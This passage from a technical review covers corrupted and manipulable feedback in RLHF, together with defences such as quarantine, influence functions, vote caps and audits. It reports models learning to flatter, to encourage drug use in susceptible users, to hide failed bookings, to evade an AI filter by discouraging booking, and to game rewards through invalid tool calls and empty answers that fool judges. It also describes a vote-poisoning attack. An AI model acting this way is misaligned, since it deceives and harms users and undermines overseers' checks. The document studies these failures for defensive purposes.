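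The guarantee for trimming also fails if the developer underestimates the number of flips. In another experiment with 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the assumed share of flipped labels that brought the policy closest to a clean one on held-out pairs. Only 15 of the 36 shares they picked were 20% or higher. A developer would not have the clean policy to compare with, and even with it, the best-performing setting is not a reliable estimate of $\varepsilon$.

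### Comparisons that arrive during training

In online RLHF, people compare new outputs while the policy is learning, so an attacker can respond to the policy's behaviour. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) reduce the influence of any one label by giving less weight to comparisons the reward model is uncertain about. They set the weight before the label arrives, so an attacker cannot change the weight by changing the label. In simulations of four attacks, the weighting reduced the total loss compared with an unweighted version of the same defence.

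Suppose there are $n$ comparisons, of which at most $C$ have flipped labels. For a policy judged on its average result, the total loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{n} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa}$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly labels respond to differences in reward. Dividing by $n$ gives the loss per comparison. If $C$ stays at 100, both terms shrink towards zero as comparisons accumulate. If a constant 5% of labels are wrong, $C = 0.05n$ and the second term stays at $0.05\,d/\kappa$ however long training continues.

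The weighting also protects only temporarily against a new trick in the policy's answers. At first the reward model is uncertain about comparisons involving the trick, so they get a low weight. As raters label more of them, the uncertainty falls and the weight rises, even if most of the labels are wrong.

Another online defence collects many comparisons of the same item. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, assume a known limit on how many answers about each item the attacker can change. Their method adjusts the average upwards to allow for those changes, so the policy doesn't abandon a good option too early. In a grid world under attack, the agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as without an attack. But the attack was very weak, since the paper's settings imply that the attacker could flip about 5 million of about 8 trillion simulated comparisons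 per item.

According to the paper, no algorithm can succeed if the attacker can change any number of comparisons. A persuasive answer that misleads raters comes close to this case, because asking more raters also increases the number misled.

### When the policy raises the corrupted share

Money or the number of accounts limits how many labels a human attacker can change. The policy has no such limit, because training changes the answers that cause the errors. Suppose a policy makes a certain kind of false claim in 1% of its answers, and in every batch raters compare two of its answers to the same prompt. When only one answer contains the claim, it is the worse answer, but 60% of raters choose it. If the claim appears in a share $f$ of answers, the corrupted share of the batch is

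$$\varepsilon = 0.6 \times 2f(1-f)$$

Suppose also that the reward model overrates the claim by 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$. If the developer uses the latest policy as the new reference for each round of training, each round multiplies the odds of the claim by about 7.4, as in the earlier example.

| Batch | Answers with the claim | Corrupted pairs in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 7% | 7.8% |
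| 3 | 36% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 97% | 3.7% |

A developer who checked the first batch and cautiously allowed for 5% corruption would already be underestimating it by the second. The last two rows are even more misleading, because the corrupted share falls while the policy gets worse. By batch five, nearly every answer is false, but the labels look clean again. Both answers in most pairs now contain the claim, so the rater has few chances to wrongly prefer an answer with the claim over one without it.

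The claim spreads in this example because it misleads more than half of the raters. If it misled only 40%, the reward model would learn to penalise it and it would become rarer. It would still spread if it usually appeared in answers that were better in other ways, as the keyword did. The raters' error rate is fixed in the example, but raters in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong outputs after the policy had been trained.

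Removing the labels to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability would make things worse here. Of 100 labels on pairs where one answer contains the claim, 60 favour the claim and 40 oppose it, so the reward model scores the claim higher by $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$. It therefore assigns a lower probability to the 40 opposing labels, which are the honest ones. Removing ten of them increases the claim's lead to $\ln(60/30) = 0.69$.

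### Quarantine and influence checks

The corrupted share can change with every batch, so developers need to check each batch before it affects the policy. Quarantine means keeping new pairs out of the training data until they pass these checks. In the example, holding back batch two would have left the false claim in 7% of answers after the next round, instead of 36%.

A developer can check a new batch of ratings by training one reward model with it and one without it, then comparing their scores on a fixed set of test pairs. Suppose adding the batch raises the score an answer gains by naming a certain law firm from 0.02 to 0.31, measured on pairs of otherwise identical answers. If retraining on the same data usually changes that figure by 0.05, the batch almost certainly caused the rise. The developer can then read the pairs in the batch that mention the firm before deciding whether to use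 them.

Retraining for every suspicious group of pairs is expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect of a single pair without retraining:

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, M^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$, $L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the loss on a small set of pairs with reliable labels, and $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs. Summing the values by batch, rater or vendor shows where the harm comes from. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the method could detect complex biases in labels and guide non-expert labellers towards experts' judgements.

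Both checks depend on which trusted pairs are in the test set. If none contains an invented statute, a batch that rewards invented statutes may not visibly change the loss on the trusted pairs. If the raters who labelled the trusted pairs believed the same false claims, honest labels will look harmful. So some trusted pairs have to come from the latest policy and be labelled by people who had better evidence than the ordinary raters.

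If training continues while labels are quarantined for two weeks of checking, the labels will apply to an outdated policy's answers by the time they are released. Pausing training keeps the labels current but delays the model.

### Limits on each source

Capping the number of labels from each rater reduces the damage from one stolen account, but an overall cap may be too loose. A 1% cap would still allow an account to supply 100 of 10,000 labels, more than the 18 flips that gave the law firm its weight. If no rater could label more than two of the 40 pairs that mention the firm, the intruder could raise the weight only to $\ln(22/18) = 0.20$. The developer can't write such a rule for every topic, but assigning pairs to raters at random has a similar effect. With 100 raters, each would label an average of 0.4 of those 40 pairs.

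A source can also be a vendor, a group of users whose votes enter the data, or a version of the policy. If the newest policy's answers get only 20% of the training weight, a batch with 27.5% corrupted pairs would add 5.5 percentage points to the corrupted share of the whole dataset. The limited weight lowers $\varepsilon$, but it may not remove a habit that appears only in the new batch, since older pairs contain no examples against it. The developer would also need to add pairs in which the habit loses or ties.

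### Returning to an earlier version

Some bad batches will pass every check, so developers should keep old reward models, old policies and the exact data used to train each. They can then score the same matched pairs with every saved reward model to find when the preference for the law firm began, and start by examining the batch added just before that.

The developer then has to restore the reward model and the policy together. A policy that has already learned the habit keeps it if only the reward model is replaced, and a new policy can learn it again from the old reward model. Text that the affected policy wrote may also be in other training sets, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The records therefore need to list every later model that used the affected labels, reward model or text.

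## Thumbs up and thumbs down from users

The tenant who asks about the deposit can also rate the answer by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down below it. These votes cost the developer nothing and come from people who use the model for their own purposes. The Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for training on them because paid annotators who follow guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

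A developer who does this gives up several protections. Users get no instructions about what makes an answer good, and the developer has no gold questions to check whether they vote carefully. Users also have a stake in the answer. A contractor has no reason to care who keeps the deposit, but the tenant hopes to hear that the landlord can't keep it, which is what answer B says. The tenant also gives the thumbs-up long before finding out that the statute does not exist.

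The model also has more opportunity to influence a user's vote than a contractor's. A contractor compares two finished answers, but a user may talk with the model about personal problems for an hour before voting, and everything the model writes in that time can change the user's mood and beliefs. Stored memories also make what the user revealed available to the model in later conversations.

Votes are also rare. Han and colleagues studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, and found that only about 0.1% of messages got one. Someone who put a heart on every message would supply as many hearts as about 1,000 average users who chatted equally often. Each vote also concerns a single answer, so a thumbs-up may reflect the answer, the topic or the user's mood. In a preference pair, the same person judges both answers to the same prompt, so a good mood cannot favour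 either.

### Training on live reactions

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
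|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's feelings probably affect the vote most.

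Developers can also base rewards on what users do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it scored the examples.

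Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempt to game the reward works like a bug report. This is plausible for code, because users tend to see it fail, but less so for flattery, because users who enjoy it have no reason to report it.

### Simulated users and the susceptible 2%

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined how far this could go by training models on votes from simulated users. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

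| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

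Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A second language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy on these votes, collected new conversations with the updated policy, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

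The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only single votes. Let $f$ be 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The loss for one answer is

$$1 - \sigma\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z\right]\right)$$

where $z$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, serves as a baseline. A thumbs-up raises the answer's probability relative to the reference model, and a thumbs-down lowers it. DPO uses the same log ratio but subtracts the ratio for a second answer to the same prompt, which votes do not supply.

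The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through safety training and behaved well in most of the settings at first. The harmful behaviours in the table appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

In those runs, harmful answers could get positive feedback from every simulated user, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users rewarded the model for encouraging their habit, and the others rewarded it for good advice. The model could read notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

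Researchers gave a model trained with 10% susceptible users the same request with different notes about the user. The user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job because of exhaustion. The model told him to take a small dose when the notes called him overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but urged him not to when they called him willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family. Because only the notes changed, this is direct evidence that the model's policy discriminates between users.

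Such a small group can be enough because a policy that can recognise susceptible users can exploit them without losing reward from other users. Selecting extreme ratings may also have magnified the group's influence. If susceptible users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could make up as much as $2/6.25 = 32\%$ of the positive examples. Real votes could have a similar effect, since people who feel strongly are probably more likely to vote.

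Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done in training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although in the methamphetamine case it also mentioned keeping him coming back. They call this motivated reasoning but draw no firm conclusion about intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Their prompt also pressed the model to keep looking for a deeper motive, which may have led it to invent one.

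### Safety training and AI filters

They first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Most of that data presumably contained nothing like a susceptible user asking for approval, so the model could learn from it without changing how it treated such users.

The safety data improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to find. Those tests were poor at detecting it even without the safety data. Models trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. The test questions did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

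The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and remove those in which the model behaved harmfully. The researchers tried one version with a general instruction, one with a list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

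In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned from the remaining borderline cases to produce answers that the filter would have rejected. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed much of this behaviour, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions counted hiding an error from the user as deception. A user would soon have discovered a false confirmation but might never have recognised the discouragement as a way to avoid admitting an error.

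### What the simulation leaves uncertain

Some details of the experiment favoured manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience, which improved their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that both are unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly vote this way, and that this would be enough for the model to learn manipulation.

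The strength of that argument depends on how easily a policy could recognise the minority. The notes in the 2% experiment made it almost explicit which users were susceptible. In further tests, where half of the users were susceptible, the model also learned to use an arbitrary cue, the user's favourite colour. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out during the conversation who was susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

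Weak cues become much less useful when susceptible users are rare. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in the messages of 90% of susceptible users and 5% of others. If half of all users are susceptible, someone who uses the phrase is susceptible 95% of the time. If only 2% are, the figure falls to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = 27\%$$

Exploiting everyone who uses the phrase then increases the policy's total reward only if it gains at least 2.7 times as much reward from a susceptible user as it loses with anyone else. A chatbot with detailed memories of its users could have much better cues than one phrase.

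No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the 2% result with real people, which would be hard to do ethically. Later studies support the assumption that people sometimes reward answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. Users apparently marked the model down when they noticed the harm, which is hard to do when the harm is a false belief.

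These votes covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from as many as 32 did not change the rate of such behaviour much. Training on raw votes may therefore be riskier than training on preferences that a developer has collected and balanced with other aims.

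Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, and another had no instructions. In a separate test with a user who kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions. But people were less satisfied with the more accurate version, rating it 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. They rated two openly flattering versions no higher than the one without instructions, so the added flattery did not raise approval. The accuracy instructions may have changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

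### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

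The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the votes probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

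An added signal can have this effect even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 and the votes raise it by 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is $-0.24 + 0.10 = -0.14$. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is $-0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02$, so training now favours flattery. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 0.25 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

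Three kinds of checks came before the release, and only one gave any warning.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed datasets | Generally good | None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Experts chatting with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off | They did not name sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test |

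The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had trained the model to get favorable votes, so a good result was likely whether the answers had improved or only become more pleasing. The experts' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on users' votes.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published days earlier, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise in either account to stop using votes as a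 reward.

Selection by training is enough to explain the case without assuming intent. The evidence is not proof, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the users' votes. OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Votes from one malicious user

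Users can also vote dishonestly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a user with no special access could change what a model asserts by voting on answers the model had generated itself. Developers have often assumed that the damage is limited because users can't write the model's answers and many other people vote. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the small model Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the simulated attacker.

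| False or harmful content | Chosen in a two-option test | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, 65% after | No visible effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No visible effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the attack.

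The last column matters more for ordinary use, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. With up to 2,000 malicious examples, the model still gave its original answers to open questions about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it produced the attacker's content 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and only had to become more likely to do so. The effect was much weaker under DPO, at 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

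The most worrying result is that the attack still had a 73% success rate in the two-option test on financial news when 100 malicious examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share, probably because they all pushed the same way, as targeted label flips by paid raters do. Unlike paid raters, users can vote without a contract or an identity check.

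### Safer ways to use votes

The simplest defence is to leave votes out of the reward and use them to find problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer can collect the answers that got a thumbs-down, have informed raters judge them, and train on those judgements. The policy then gets no direct reward for a user's approval. Thumbs-up answers need checking too, since users may like a false answer or believe the model made a booking when it didn't.

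Some of the incentive returns if the developer uses votes to decide which model to release. Han and colleagues recommend checking new models against their heart predictor, whose scores correlated at 0.95 with live results across ten versions of the chatbot. Choosing among ten finished models optimises for votes much less than thousands of training steps do, because the developer can select only behaviour that one of the ten already has. But the GPT-4o update shows that even one such choice can lead to the release of a bad model.

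Waiting before asking for a rating helps when the user learns in the meantime how the answer turned out. A month later, the tenant could say whether the landlord returned the deposit. Customers in the simulated shop rated the chatbot lower once they knew what they had bought. Asking later only whether the user is satisfied is weaker, because someone who still believes a false answer will still be satisfied with it.

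Continued use of the product is an even weaker measure. A user may read a hundred answers before deciding whether to stay, and that one decision does not show which answers were good. Han and colleagues found such long-term signals harder to model than hearts. They also found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later, so rewarding continued use might encourage much the same cheerful style. It could also reward dependence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title develops over time, and people who find their friends harder to talk to may well return to the chatbot more often.

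Limits on each user's votes are most useful against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, although Hillel and colleagues did not test them. With a limit of five votes per account, someone who needs 100 votes needs 20 accounts. The limit has to be a fixed number, because a percentage of the large total number of votes would be far too loose. Developers can also limit how many votes on one narrow subject enter a training run, which restricts an attacker with many accounts.

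Per-user caps do not stop a model from exploiting susceptible users, because each of them might vote only once. To detect this, developers have to compare how the model treats different groups of users. Suppose it gives harmful advice to 80% of a susceptible 2% of users and to 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is 2.6%, which might pass for a small decline in quality, but the separate rates for the two groups make the problem obvious. The groups must be narrow enough to isolate the susceptible users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. Such comparisons can show whether manipulation works better in one country or subject than another, but an average for a whole country could easily hide a susceptible 2%.

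A developer may not know which groups to compare, and the favourite-colour experiment suggests that the cue could be almost anything. To avoid guessing which memory matters, the developer can have the model answer a sample of real requests twice, with and without the stored memories, and have an auditor judge the pairs of answers that differ most. The sample has to be large if targeting is rare, and the method misses cues in the request itself, because the developer cannot remove them without changing the question.

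## Checking ratings with AI judges and random audits

A developer who doubts a rating can get a second opinion from an AI judge or a human expert. An AI judge can check every answer for under a cent each, while an expert who looks up the statute that applies to a tenant's question costs far more and can audit only a small sample. Both can catch mistakes in ratings already collected. But if the policy's reward also depends on the second opinion, training favours answers that get past both checks, and an error rate measured beforehand becomes unreliable.

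### Empty answers that an AI judge accepted

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case by accident while training a policy on questions with known answers. The judge, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. The reward was 1 if the judge accepted the response and 0 if not. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock phrase for introducing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

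The researchers then gave ten empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judge that failed in training would have passed an ordinary test. On 500 normal responses, its verdicts agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Those responses came from a model that worked through the problems, so the test contained nothing like the text that training later produced.

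Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. Its average acceptance of empty responses fell to 50.9%, but its acceptance on school arithmetic rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For a smaller judge from the same family, the average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question worked better in mathematics, where the judge only has to compare two results. This cut acceptance on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

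The last row of the table shows the most successful remedy. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fragments did not include any of the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something general about answers without content. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it had not simply become stricter. The method depends on easily producing answers that are certainly wrong, which is much harder with persuasive falsehoods than with fragments.

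### Credit for requirements that answers did not meet

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the total becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions. They measured the judge's mistakes with a panel of three stronger models from different companies, whose verdicts did not affect the reward.

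Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the incorrect share of new credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%. For policies two and four times as large, the share also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share showed no upward trend and stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

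Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria by the panel's standard. The share was much higher among new credits because a policy can gain reward wherever the judge is too generous, so its gains come disproportionately from the judge's errors. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed that the answers got worse. Under the weak judge, these scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their improvement by step 450.

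The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same types and in nearly the same proportions. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, inferred claims that the answer never stated, or gave credit for a related topic. Using one to check the other would therefore remove many errors, but it wouldn't cover the weaknesses they share.

A better judge also cannot repair a rubric that leaves something out. After the policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred it to the original on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on the absence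 of errors or other faults. A second judge using the same rubric would miss the same faults, so at least one check should assess the whole answer without the rubric.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A developer can list a judge's weaknesses before training, but the policy may never produce most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one it will exploit from a quantity they call exposure:

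$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces a pattern, and FPR (the false positive rate) is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is wrongly accepted 61% of the time earns about 6.2, so the policy should learn it first even though the judge catches it more often.

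To test this, Lyu and colleagues took 14 known patterns of empty or manipulative answers and fine-tuned a small policy to produce each at a controlled rate. They then trained it on mathematics problems against seven judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 and the highest false positive rate in only six. Six further runs used two patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

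Accuracy on a fixed test was a misleading way to choose a judge. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited on hard problems in all three of its runs, while the other was exploited in one. Newer judges were not always safer either. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted one pattern of meaningless answer on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

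Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $a$ of the answers, each accepted answer gets a training signal of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}}$$

This is 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 if it accepts 64%. On a problem the policy rarely solves, an answer that tricks the judge may be the only one in the group that gets a reward, and the algorithm then reinforces it strongly.

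When one pattern is blocked, the policy may exploit another instead, so a developer should recalculate exposure after each repair. In two of four runs where a rule rejected one pattern, that pattern was the one the policy had exploited first. Blocking it delayed the first exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. The evidence for the method is also narrow, since it comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and runs of 300 steps. Without the special fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 patterns. The method ranks only weaknesses that someone has already listed, so it gives no score to an unfamiliar way of making false claims persuasive.

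### When people and AI judges make the same mistakes

No attentive person would accept a punctuation mark as a solution, so pairing a rater with an AI judge works well against that kind of failure. Suppose each accepts a share $p$ of misleading answers and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The share that both accept is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

At $p = 30\%$, the chance that both checks err is 9% if their errors are independent, 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 30% if they always err together, in which case the second check adds nothing.

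Errors by human raters and AI judges are most likely to be independent when they have different causes. A rater can get tired or misread a long answer, while an AI judge can react to an odd string of characters. Their errors coincide when the answer is misleading and both rely on the same text. Neither a hurried rater nor a judge without access to legal databases can tell that the tenant's statute does not exist.

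Developers can also give an AI judge the same weaknesses as human raters by training it on human preferences or choosing it because it agrees with raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) distinguishes reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree, from validity, meaning that they measure the right thing. The paper notes that researchers have mostly justified AI judges by their correlation with human ratings, which is weak support if the ratings may be invalid. A judge that shared the raters' tendency to favor confident citations would do well on such a test.

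Training then concentrates the policy's answers on the errors that both the raters and the judge tend to miss. Suppose 95% of its misleading answers contain crude errors, which raters accept 40% of the time and the judge 10%. The other 5% cite an invented source, which each accepts 90% of the time. If raters and the judge err independently within each group, $0.95 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 81\% = 7.9\%$ of misleading answers pass both checks. Now suppose that each round's misleading answers have the same mix as those that passed the round before.

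| Round | Misleading answers with an invented source | Misleading answers that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 52% | 44% |
| 3 | 96% | 78% |

The policy has shifted to errors that both checks miss, though each check still catches the kinds of errors it caught before. A second judge from another company might not help, since even frontier models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Giving the judge a legal database would help more, because an invented citation would be missing from the database however convincing it looked.

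### How large an audit penalty must be

Audits rely on better evidence instead of wider coverage, so whether they can deter misleading answers depends on the penalty. Let $g$ be the extra reward that a misleading answer earns over an honest one when nobody audits it. The developer audits each answer with probability $q$, and a misleading answer that fails the audit scores $P$ below an honest one. On average, misleading then changes the reward by

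$$(1-q)\,g - qP$$

Misleading pays as long as this is positive. To make it negative, the developer needs

$$P > g\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

At $q = 2\%$, the penalty has to exceed $49g$. If a reward model overrates the invented statute by 0.2 points, as in an earlier example, the penalty has to exceed 9.8 points.

This assumes perfect auditors. If they recognise a misleading answer with probability $d$, and wrongly penalise an honest one with probability $a$, the honest answer also has an expected cost of $qaP$, and the condition becomes

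$$P > g\,\frac{1-qd}{q(d-a)}$$

Auditors no better than the experts who checked assessments of teaching videos ($d = 44\%$, $a = 10\%$) would need far larger penalties.

| Share of answers audited | Penalty needed with perfect auditors | Penalty needed with $d = 44\%$, $a = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $49g$ | $146g$ |
| 10% | $9g$ | $28g$ |
| 50% | $1g$ | $4.6g$ |
| 100% | 0 | $1.6g$ |

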